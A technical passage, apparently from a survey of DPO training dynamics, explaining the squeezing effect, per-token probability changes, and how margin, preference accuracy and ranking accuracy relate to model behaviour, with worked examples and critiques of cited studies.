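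## Where the lost probability goes

When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely, but the pair doesn't determine which ones. Ren and Sutherland argue that at each position most of the probability goes to the token that was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and derive it from the softmax function and the way training lowers the probability of the rejected response.

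### A downward push on one token

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum, to which every token in the vocabulary contributes. Training can therefore lower the log-probability by reducing the token's own logit or by raising other logits, which increases the sum. A gradient step does both. If the rejected token has probability p_y and the step has size s, the logits change as follows:

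rejected token: −s(1 − p_y)

any other token i: +s × p_i

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest logit increase.

Suppose a model continues "The film was" with "good", "great", "fine" or "dull". The table shows the result of one step with s = 1, first when "dull" is the rejected token and then when "good" is.

| Token | Before | Logit change, "dull" rejected | After | Logit change, "good" rejected | After |
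|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| great | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 | +0.20 | 0.28 |
| fine | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 | +0.09 | 0.11 |
| dull | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

When "dull" is rejected, it loses only 0.008, because its probability was already very low. But "good" gains 0.10, most of it from "great" and "fine", which were not rejected. Their logits rose, but by less than the logit of "good", so their probabilities fell. A second step of the same size gives 0.89, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.0004. This time "dull" loses less than 0.002 and "good" gains another 0.09.

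When "good" is rejected, its probability falls by about 0.10 and all three alternatives become more likely. "Great", the most likely of them, gets about three quarters of the total increase.

### Guarantees and trends

Ren and Sutherland prove that a downward push of any size, from any starting probabilities, makes the rejected token less likely and the most likely of the other tokens more likely. This is because the rejected token's logit falls while all the others rise, and none rises by more than the logit of the most likely other token.

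In summarising the second result, they also say that this token receives most of the lost probability, but their proof does not establish that. If all tokens start out equally likely, the others share the gain equally, as the paper shows.

The remaining three statements are what the paper calls trends. Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose. The effect is stronger when the model's distribution is more concentrated, and also when the rejected token is less likely. For a very small step, one condition accounts for all three. A token i other than the rejected one gains probability only if

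p_i + p_y > sum of the squares of all the probabilities

In the example, the sum of squares is 0.54. With "dull" rejected, the left side is 0.71 for "good" but only 0.21 for "great", so "good" gains probability and "great" loses it. With "good" rejected, p_y alone is 0.70, which already exceeds 0.54, so every alternative gains. As a distribution concentrates on a single token, the sum of squares approaches one, and hardly any other token can meet the condition.

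Ren and Sutherland illustrate the trends with a simulated 50-class classifier. They first pushed down class 11, the most likely one, and the probability moved to classes 6, 9 and 10, which were also fairly likely. They then started again and pushed down class 42, whose probability was about 0.00001. Class 11 gained a lot, and classes 6, 9 and 10 fell sharply along with the rest. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger. They suspect that the step was also effectively larger in the 1,000-class simulation, because the step's size in logits grows with the squared length of the hidden state.

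Both the proofs and the simulation keep the hidden state fixed and include only the downward push. They describe one component of a DPO update at one position.

### Why unlikely rejected responses do more damage

A response sampled from the model being trained consists mostly of high-probability tokens. Lowering its probability therefore resembles rejecting "good", where the alternatives share the substantial probability that the rejected token loses. A response from a person or another model usually contains some tokens that the model being trained would almost never write. Lowering their probability resembles rejecting "dull", where the update barely changes how often the model writes the rejected token but moves probability from reasonable alternatives to the most likely token.

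Whether this does harm depends on which token is most likely. If "good" is the best continuation, the model loses some variety but not quality. But the update strengthens whatever the model already favoured, including its errors, regardless of the label in the preference pair. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason DPO tends to work better with on-policy pairs.

The two kinds of data differ in degree. Samples from a model include an occasional unlikely token, and DPO makes the rejected responses less likely during training. A run that begins with on-policy pairs therefore drifts towards the more damaging case unless the developers collect new samples. Ren (2025) extends the analysis in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and expects squeezing to intensify late in training for this reason. The shrinking DPO weight counteracts this, but only weakly when β is small.

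### Why the two responses have to diverge

DPO always pairs the downward push on the rejected token with an upward push on the preferred one. If the preferred token is "great" and the rejected one is "dull", the upward push changes each token's logit by −s times that token's probability, and adds a further s to the logit of "great". The downward push makes equal and opposite proportional changes, so these cancel, leaving +1 for the logit of "great", −1 for that of "dull" and no change for the other two. The probabilities of "good", "great", "fine" and "dull" become about 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003, so the most likely token now loses probability and the preferred one gains it. Razin and colleagues' proof about one-token responses relies on this cancellation.

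The cancellation requires both pushes to act on the same distribution, which means that the text before the two tokens must be identical. Ren gives the example of a preferred response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". Treating "don't" as a single token, the update works as follows:

| Position | Text before it in each response | Effect of the two pushes |
|---|---|---|
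| 1 | The prompt in both | Both act on "I" and cancel completely |
| 2 | "I" in both | "Think" rises, "don't" falls, the proportional terms cancel |
| 3 | "I think" and "I don't" | The pushes act on different distributions |

At the third position, training pushes down "believe" after "I don't", with no upward push on that distribution. If "know" is the most likely continuation, its probability rises. The same happens at every later position of the rejected response. In a real network the cancellation fades gradually, because similar texts produce similar hidden states, so an upward push in one context still has some effect in another.

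Ren argues that squeezing can affect the preferred response as well as the rejected one because the effect spreads between training examples. Each preferred response receives a strong upward push from its own pair and a weak downward influence from the rejected responses in thousands of other pairs, and the weak influences add up. Ren expects the upward pushes in those other pairs to matter less because many continuations of a text are acceptable. Upward pushes therefore spread probability among many different tokens, whereas downward pushes on different tokens all favour the same most likely one.

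To test this, Ren trained a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed hidden states. The training sequences were random. Upward pushes alone made the model's distributions flatter, while paired upward and downward pushes of equal strength made them more concentrated, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training. Paired pushes therefore do not necessarily cancel when their contexts differ. The effect could be larger or smaller in real text, because random sequences lack the long shared phrases of many preference pairs, and the pushes in this experiment, unlike DPO's, did not weaken as the margin grew.

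### Tracking responses in Pythia and Qwen1.5

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 pairs each from the public datasets UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogue data. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked the log-probabilities of responses outside the pair. These included ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words.

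The order in which these responses lost probability is consistent with DPO pushing the preferred response up and the rejected response down. The preferred response fell more slowly than its rewordings, and the rejected response fell faster than its rewordings. Rewordings of the preferred response also fell more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, although training included neither. All of these responses lost probability, though the preferred ones typically rose at first. Even the random strings, which resemble neither response, lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate, so similarity to the rejected response cannot fully explain the decline.

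To find which tokens had gained probability, the researchers gave the model the preferred response up to each position and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum of these values over a response, averaged over the 500 prompts, rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes over the data). This corresponds to a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ in the product of the probabilities. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90.

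Each greedy token is the model's most likely continuation of the preferred response up to that point, not of its own previous choices, so together these tokens do not form a text that the model would write. For example, if the preferred response is "I think so", the most likely token might be "Yes" at the start, "am" after "I", and "that" after "I think". The measurement would then follow "Yes am that". Ren points out that the sequence need not be grammatical.

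The researchers also identified the most likely tokens again at each measurement, so these could change during training. The rise from −113 to −63 therefore shows that the model's distributions along the preferred text became much more concentrated, but not that the probability went to the tokens that were most likely before DPO, as squeezing predicts. The rise also doesn't isolate the effect of the downward push, because SFT raises the same quantity without one.

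Two further results make the explanation more plausible. Ren repeated the measurement with a random string of words in place of the preferred text, and the greedy tokens' probability also rose, which suggests that probability concentrates on these tokens generally and not only in response to the training examples. When Ren and Sutherland included the rejected responses in SFT, so that these responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began, the greedy tokens gained less probability. The second experiment is the closest to a causal test, because it changes the condition that matters in the theory and leaves the DPO stage unchanged.

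### Does the probability concentrate or disperse?

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) give a different account of where the lost probability goes. The title refers to three claims about DPO: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to responses outside the preference data. They write that the probability will "randomly disperse" among these unseen responses.

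The argument starts from the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The ratio of the rejected response's slope to the preferred response's slope is −π(y⁺ | x)/π(y⁻ | x). If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.01, the loss is 40 times as steep for the rejected response. For β below one, as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its slope grows without limit and the preferred response's slope vanishes. From then on, the paper argues, the preferred response's probability tends to fall along with the rejected one's because the two responses share tokens and patterns.

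Much of this imbalance comes from the choice of units, since the two slopes are always equal in size when measured per unit of log-probability. In the paper's appendix, the gradients with respect to individual tokens' logits also have a similar scale for the two responses. The slopes do not explain why the preferred response's probability falls, and the paper gives a verbal argument, but no derivation, for the claim that this fall leads to random dispersion.

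Yan and colleagues tested the idea with a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two did not appear in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, but later lost probability while the two unseen responses gained it. The preferred and rejected responses started with a probability of either 0.12, to represent on-policy data, or 0.02, to represent off-policy data. The effect was smallest when both started at 0.12.

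These starting values help reconcile the two accounts. If all eight responses in the preference data start at 0.02, they hold only 0.16 of the probability, so each unseen response starts at about 0.42. That makes the unseen responses the most likely, so squeezing should raise their probability. The same holds if only the preferred or only the rejected responses start at 0.02, since that leaves about 0.22 for each unseen response. In the on-policy case, each unseen response starts at only about 0.02, so squeezing doesn't explain its gain. If the logits could be adjusted freely, the preferred response would have risen at the expense of the unseen ones, so the gain must come from the weights that the network shares across prompts and responses.

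In both accounts, therefore, probability can move to responses outside the preference data. The most likely token at a given position is often in neither response, and a response made of such tokens counts as unseen. The accounts differ on whether the probability spreads at random or concentrates. An experiment with only two unseen responses can hardly distinguish these outcomes, but Ren and Sutherland's measurements in real language models support concentration.

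In their experiments with language models, Yan and colleagues recorded log-probabilities only for the preferred and rejected responses. They trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English model, for one epoch on mathematics problems, using four combinations of data. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token.

| Preferred response from | Rejected response from | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
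|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| The dataset's solutions | The model itself | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| The model itself | A Qwen model | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| The dataset's solutions | A Qwen model | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The preferred responses became slightly less likely when both responses came from the model itself, and more likely in the other three cases. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same responses showed the same pattern of increases and decreases.

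Squeezing alone cannot explain these results. In the last row, the rejected responses come from another model, and the preferred ones start far from what Baichuan2 would write. If squeezing had dominated, the preferred responses should have lost probability, but the upward push on them was stronger. The results may differ from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 runs partly because Baichuan2 trained for one epoch and those models for eight, since their preferred responses also rose at first. Squeezing may still have occurred in Baichuan2, because a preferred response and the most likely tokens can both gain probability at the expense of everything else.

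### An objection from whole training runs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, accept the analysis of a single downward push but dispute its use as an explanation of DPO. They argue that the effect of one update may not persist over thousands of updates in which an upward push also acts. They also argue that a record of rising and falling log-probabilities, like Ren and Sutherland's, reflects both pushes at once, so it cannot be used to work out what either one did.

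Their alternative, endpoint probing, works backwards from the end of training. The researchers let the final model answer prompts that were not in the training data, always taking the most likely next token. They then return to earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and ask whether each push would have moved the model towards those final answers. Let h be the gradient of the final answers' average log-probability, and g⁺ and g⁻ the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses. For each pair, the scores are

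upward push: β(1 − σ(m)) × h·g⁺

downward push: −β(1 − σ(m)) × h·g⁻

A positive score means the push makes the final answers more likely. The method can separate the two pushes because gradients add. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the actual effect of single updates and found an almost perfect correlation.

The researchers first tested a machine unlearning method that uses only rejected responses. The downward push had a positive score throughout training, so it can steer a model towards particular answers on its own. This result agrees with Ren and Sutherland's account.

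The results for DPO were different. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback after SFT. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the upward push accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers, and the downward push had no clear steering effect. On out-of-distribution prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, the upward push at first moved the model towards its final answers and the downward push moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal on such prompts.

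A push away from the final answers could harm training, or it could act as a regulariser, which improves the result by restraining training. To find out, Wang and colleagues removed the downward push early in training and, in a separate run, the upward push late in training. Both changes lowered the win rate against the SFT model. The researchers conclude that the downward push acts as a regulariser early in DPO and shapes the model's answers only later, and only on out-of-distribution prompts.

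The removal test shows that the early downward push is useful. The evidence that the push works as a regulariser is weaker, because removing any useful part of the loss would lower the win rate.

Using final answers as the target also limits what can be learned from the scores. The finished model nearly always gives its own answers a higher probability than the starting model did, so the two pushes together must move towards those answers over the whole run. The positive total that Wang and colleagues report for DPO is therefore almost guaranteed, and the informative result is how it divides between the pushes. Even that division is measured over complete answers, not individual positions. If a downward push raises the probability of the most likely token at some position, but the final answer contains a different token there, the score may be negative even though squeezing has occurred.

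The objection is thus stronger against the claim that squeezing determines what a DPO-trained model eventually writes than against the claim that squeezing concentrates the distribution at individual positions, which endpoint probing does not measure. The two accounts also partly agree on timing. Ren expects squeezing to grow as the rejected responses become unlikely, and Wang and colleagues find that the downward push begins to shape answers late in training, though not on prompts like those in the training data. A more direct test would separate the two pushes, as Wang and colleagues do, for the tokens that were most likely before DPO, and measure how much of those tokens' gain comes from the downward push.

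## Which tokens change in the text

DPO can lower a response's log-probability by a little at many tokens or by a lot at one, with very different effects on the text. Suppose it lowers the log-probability of every token in a 200-token response by 0.05. Each token loses about 5% of its probability, which would rarely change what the model writes at any one position, but the whole response loses 10 units of log-probability and becomes about 22,000 times less likely. If one token loses all 10 units instead, the total is the same, but the model will almost never write that token in that context. With β = 0.1, the response's implicit reward is −1 in both cases, so the DPO loss doesn't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires comparing token probabilities before and after DPO at each position.

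### Measuring change at one position

To see which tokens change, researchers give the same partial text to the model before and after training and compare the two predictions for the next token.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, use a measure based on ranks. They have the later model write an answer, always choosing its most likely token, and look up how the earlier model ranked each of these tokens. They call a position unshifted if the earlier model also ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower.

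Another measure is the divergence between the two next-token distributions, which covers every token in the vocabulary. Researchers use either the KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the average next-token KL divergences at each position, where the averages are over text that the trained model writes.

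The per-token implicit reward is β times the log-ratio for the token that appears in the text. Summing these values over a response gives the response's implicit reward. The values don't show which alternative tokens gained or lost probability.

Ranks and divergences can give very different measures of change. If three tokens go from probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the position is unshifted, although the KL divergence is 0.49. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19, and the first and last swap places, the position is shifted, but the divergence is only 0.002. Ranks therefore miss the kind of concentration expected from the squeezing effect, and they exaggerate change where the earlier model gave several tokens similar probabilities.

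### Early evidence from aligned models

Lin and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama-2 with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. In a comparison of three pairs of models, 5–7% of positions were shifted. Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about a dog breed, were mostly at unshifted positions. The shifts were larger near the start of an answer.

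The base model is given the aligned model's text up to each position, so an unshifted position does not mean that the base model would have written the same answer on its own. For example, the base model can often continue an answer well after "Thank you for asking! The", but it might not have begun that way.

The study is weak evidence about DPO. Each of its three pairs compares a base model with a tuned one. Two of the tuned models had only SFT, and the third had both SFT and RLHF. Because no pair starts from an SFT checkpoint, and SFT alone shifted a similar share of positions, the figures don't show how much preference training adds.

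*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) applied the same test to larger Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo models, again comparing base models with fully trained ones. Most shifted positions occurred where the base model was uncertain. On mathematics word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its chat version disagreed about the top token more than 90% of the time when the base model gave its first choice a probability below 0.1. The rank measure would partly produce this pattern anyway, since a small change can reorder nearly equal tokens. But these positions also affected performance. When a small aligned model supplied the next word wherever the large base model was uncertain, which affected about 10% of tokens, the pair averaged 57.9% on eleven benchmarks, against 56.7% for the large chat model.

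### Measurements of the DPO stage

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) provide one of the few published measurements that isolate the effect of DPO, in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained an SFT version of Mistral 7B with DPO on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using values of β from 0.1 down to 0.005. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the change in log-probability over the validation set. Tokens generally became less likely, and a small group changed far more than the rest. This group was larger at lower values of β. As an example of an extreme change, they cite −10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely on average.

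Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-response token's probability fell the most, and models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty in DPO's theory, which applies to the whole response, does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

Such changes do not always make the model worse. The team used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to about 800 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 14.0% at β = 0.1 to 16.3% at β = 0.01, where large changes were more common, and fell to 12.4% at β = 0.005.

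These results are averages for each vocabulary entry, so they can't be compared with the 5–7% of shifted positions that Lin and colleagues found. A word that changes greatly in one context and hardly at all in others will have a modest average. The Zephyr and Tülu 2 projects published their SFT and DPO models, which would make it easy to count unshifted, marginal and shifted positions for DPO alone, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

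### Do early tokens carry most of the signal?

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also isolates preference training, by comparing a Llama-3 8B SFT model with a model trained from it through repeated rounds of DPO. On 1,000 prompts, the KL divergence between the two was high at the first tokens of a response and much lower later. As with the base models, the divergence may fall because the early tokens have already set the direction of the answer.

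The team then let the DPO model write only the first tokens of each answer and the SFT model write the rest. In another version, the DPO model wrote only the tokens at positions where the divergence exceeded a threshold. At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, both methods achieved higher reward than blending the two models' predictions at every position. Much of DPO's gain in reward-model score therefore comes from the early, high-divergence positions.

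A further experiment moved the question from writing to training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on about 80,000 pairs, keeping only the beginning of each response, and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Part of each response in training | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.45% | 22.37% |
| All | 24.90% | 23.92% |
| First 50% | 25.19% | 24.15% |
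| First 40% | 24.85% | 23.57% |
| First 33% | 23.51% | 23.43% |
| First 25% | 21.13% | 20.96% |

Training on the first half of each response worked as well as training on all of it, but training on the first quarter gave no improvement over the original model. "Early" here therefore means the first 40–50% of a response, which can be a hundred tokens or more. The differences are also small. The entire gain from DPO was 3.5 points, and with about 800 prompts, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The experiment used one model and one dataset.

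The result may arise because the second half of a response contains little information about which response is better, or because it contains the same information as the first half, as when an answer is clumsy throughout, which is common for clumsy answers. Training on only the second halves would distinguish these explanations. If it worked equally well, the signal would be spread through the response rather than concentrated at the start.

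Reward models showed a similar pattern. A reward model trained on complete human-written responses scored 70.1% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for one trained on only the first half of each response and 67.1% for one trained on only the first quarter. Because people wrote these responses, the pattern is not just a by-product of how language models write.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) applies the idea by giving later tokens progressively less weight in the loss. Evaluators preferred the resulting model to a DPO model, with win rates of 67% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, and 69% on AlpacaEval 2, counting ties as half. But giving later tokens less weight also limits how much extra length can add to the margin, so the gain may not come only from the early tokens.

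### Can DPO find the tokens that matter?

The labels in DPO's data apply to whole responses, but the per-token implicit rewards divide each response's total among its tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive what these values mean in an ideally trained model. Let V be the value of an unfinished response, which is the reward that the best model can still expect from that point, less the KL penalty. Then, for each token,

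β log(π⋆/π₀) = r + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

where r is the reward for the token itself. Suppose a summary earns a reward of 1 at the end if it is accurate and 0 if not. If its value is 0.6 before a wrong salary figure and 0.1 after it, the figure has an implicit reward of −0.5. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so its value drops out of the margin, as log Z did in the original derivation.

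The researchers looked for this behaviour in Pythia 2.8B after DPO on Reddit summaries. In the correct summary of one post, the writer had been offered 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers changed this to 250k for a management position. The model's per-token implicit rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. The change was clear at the second error even though it came after the first.

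Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They show examples but do not count how often the method finds an error or how often it flags a correct word. The figure of 250k contradicts the post, so the SFT model probably gave it a low probability, and DPO may change the log-probability of unlikely tokens a lot whether or not they are wrong. Testing a correct but surprising word would be a useful control. The equation holds for the ideal model, but real labels constrain only the sums over responses, so two models can fit the labels equally well while dividing the credit among tokens very differently.

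### Frequent tokens

DPO multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same β. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that this gives common tokens too much influence. In Anthropic's dialogue data, 69 vocabulary entries make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair share. Tokens this common are mostly function words, punctuation, spaces and formatting marks.

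To test whether such tokens help identify the better response, the team gave complete and edited responses to PairRM, an existing reward model. PairRM agreed with the human labels 67.8% of the time on complete responses, 61.4% without the frequent tokens, and 56.7% with the same number of tokens deleted at random. With only the frequent tokens left, agreement was 51.7%, barely better than chance. Deleting words makes the text unnatural, so the comparison with random deletion is more informative than the drop from 67.8%.

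Common tokens can make up a large share of the text but a smaller share of the gradient, because a model predicts many of them with near certainty and their gradients are then small. More direct evidence comes from saved checkpoints of DPO runs, where the team computed the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with and without the frequent tokens. Leaving these tokens out lowered the cosine between the two gradients at every checkpoint. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, a lower cosine makes it less likely that both log-probabilities fall together, if the lengths of the gradients stay the same.

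Saini and colleagues then trained models with about 50 of the most frequent tokens removed from the margin. The tokens stayed in the text and in the vocabulary, so their probabilities could still change indirectly. Compared with DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gains on Arena-Hard were 1.6 and 1.3 points. On MT-Bench, where a judge gives marks out of ten, they were 0.23 and 0.10. The Llama model's results with other selections of tokens make the explanation less certain:

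| Tokens removed from the margin | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.2% |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.1% |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7% |
| 50 at random | 50.2% |
| 50 of medium frequency | 49.7% |

Removing 25 frequent tokens made the model worse than plain DPO, and so did removing 100. If frequent tokens merely diluted the signal, removing 25 should have helped a little. The team compared the cut-offs on the same benchmark it used to report the improvement, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best of three. Its lists of frequent tokens also include the marker that ends a response, which fell more than any other common token in the measurements by Liu and colleagues. Protecting that one token from DPO's direct effect may explain some of the benefit.

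### Credit that drifts during training

The tokens with the largest implicit rewards change during DPO training, so a list fixed early in the run misses many of those with the largest rewards later. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the per-token rewards of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 examples while DPO trained it on 2,000 others. They compared the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, early and late in the run. The two groups overlapped by 56%, compared with 20% expected by chance, so early rewards predict later ones, but not well. Some of the change is probably noise, because rewards varied more between checkpoints at positions where the reference model was uncertain about the next token.

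Se-DPO, the method the paper proposes, recalculates a weight for each token at every training step. A small network computes it from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty, and the weights in each response average one. For comparison, the researchers also calculated weights once, after about 4% of training, and then kept them fixed. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on pairs of its own responses ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, were:

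| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed token weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large, and Se-DPO still leads DPO by nine points on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. But its MT-Bench score fell below the original model's. When a different reward model ranked the pairs, Se-DPO scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.0 for DPO. In that run, it scored above 9 in writing and the humanities but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. The method tends to give more weight to tokens whose probabilities have already moved far from the reference model's, which may amplify mistakes as well as preferences.

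The fixed weights performed poorly, which is consistent with drift, but the comparison is a weak test of drift because the implicit rewards are still small and noisy after 4% of training. Weights from a finished DPO run would also be fixed and might work much better.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to change token probabilities at few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position in the trained models' own answers to competition mathematics problems. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the training recipe DAPO and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which restricts updates more tightly.

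The remaining positions had a large effect on accuracy. Taking a small fraction of tokens from the trained model gradually raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. "The" was among the most common tokens at positions with high divergence, yet most of its occurrences were at positions that barely changed. If DPO behaves similarly, a mask based on the token alone will remove some of the positions that matter.

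The figures of 83% and 98% cannot be applied to DPO, because neither comes from a DPO run. They describe mathematical text, in which most numerals and operators were at positions that hardly changed. They also depend on the training method, as the gap between DAPO and SimpleRL shows. Both of those methods learn from on-policy answers, whereas DPO often uses off-policy pairs. SFT also usually learns from off-policy text, and it changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did when applied to the same base model. The share of positions that DPO changes may therefore depend heavily on whether its pairs are on-policy or off-policy.

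## What the margin and preference accuracy say about behaviour

DPO training software normally logs the margin and the preference accuracy. Both use only responses already in the dataset, and they measure how the probabilities of those responses have changed since training began. A model can do well on both while its own answers get worse. Ranking accuracy leaves out the reference model and compares the probabilities that the trained model now gives to the two responses in each pair. Of these four measures, only the win rate requires the trained model to write new answers, which a judge compares with another model's.

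| Measure | Models involved | Texts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Trained and reference | Both responses in a pair | Growth of the log-probability gap since the start, times β |
| Preference accuracy | Trained and reference | Both responses in each pair | Share of pairs in which the gap has moved in favour of the preferred response |
| Ranking accuracy | Trained only | Both responses in each pair | Share of pairs in which the preferred response is now the likelier one |
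| Win rate | Trained, a comparison model and a judge | New answers from both models | How often the judge prefers the trained model's answer |

When training starts, every margin is zero, so preference accuracy depends only on how zero margins are counted. It is 0% if only positive margins count as correct and 50% if a zero counts as half. Ranking accuracy is already meaningful at that point, because the reference model usually gives one of the two responses a higher probability.

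Published comparisons sometimes mix preference accuracy with ranking accuracy. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.18% to 57.41%. The first figure is a ranking accuracy, because it compares plain probabilities under the SFT model, while the second compares implicit rewards under the DPO model. The 57.41% is above the 50% expected by chance, but the two figures don't show that the DPO model gives the better advertisement the higher probability more often than the SFT model did.

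### A worked pair

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that the reference model finds the rejected response much likelier than the preferred one. Training changes the two log-probabilities as follows:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before | −120 | −100 |
| Log-probability after | −125 | −115 |
| Change | −5 | −15 |
| Implicit reward | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The margin is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0, so the pair counts as correct for preference accuracy, and its loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. But the rejected response is still e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the preferred one, so the pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy, as it did before training. Training has also made both responses less likely, the preferred one by a factor of about 150 and the rejected one by a factor of about 3.3 million. The win rate cannot be calculated from these numbers, because they don't include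 any answer that the model would be likely to write.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the exact condition for correcting such a ranking in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Let c be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one. To change the order, training has to raise the preferred response's log-probability by c relative to the rejected one's, so the margin has to reach βc. The trained model therefore ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −log σ(βc) (Theorem 4.1). Here c is 20 and βc is 2, so the loss must fall from 0.313 to below 0.127 before the ranking flips.

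| Reference model's error, c | Loss needed with β = 0.1 | Loss needed with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.007 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

The gap must grow by the same amount for every β, but a larger β makes the gradient fade sooner. With β = 0.5, a pair with c = 20 has almost no influence on training by the time its ranking is about to change. Two pairs can therefore have the same loss even if the model ranks one correctly and gets the other badly wrong.

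A pair can also count as a failure for preference accuracy even though the model ranks it correctly. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses go from −100 and −120 to −102 and −116, the margin is −0.6, but the preferred response's log-probability is still higher by 14.

### How tuned models rank the responses in preference datasets

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of published models on 1,000 examples sampled from each of several common datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60%. The untuned and SFT models used as references also ranked poorly. Further SFT on the preferred responses hardly helped, which is unsurprising because SFT on one response gives no information about how it compares with another.

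How far the 60% is above chance depends on how many responses the model has to rank. With two responses, random guessing is right 50% of the time. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and the researchers counted a prompt as correct only if the model put all four in the right order, which random guessing achieves about 4% of the time.

A low score might be the best that the objective permits, because DPO also holds the model close to its reference. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues derived the ranking that perfect training would produce. If a share q of people prefer y⁺ to y⁻, the ideal model satisfies

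π⋆(y⁺ | x)/π⋆(y⁻ | x) = π₀(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

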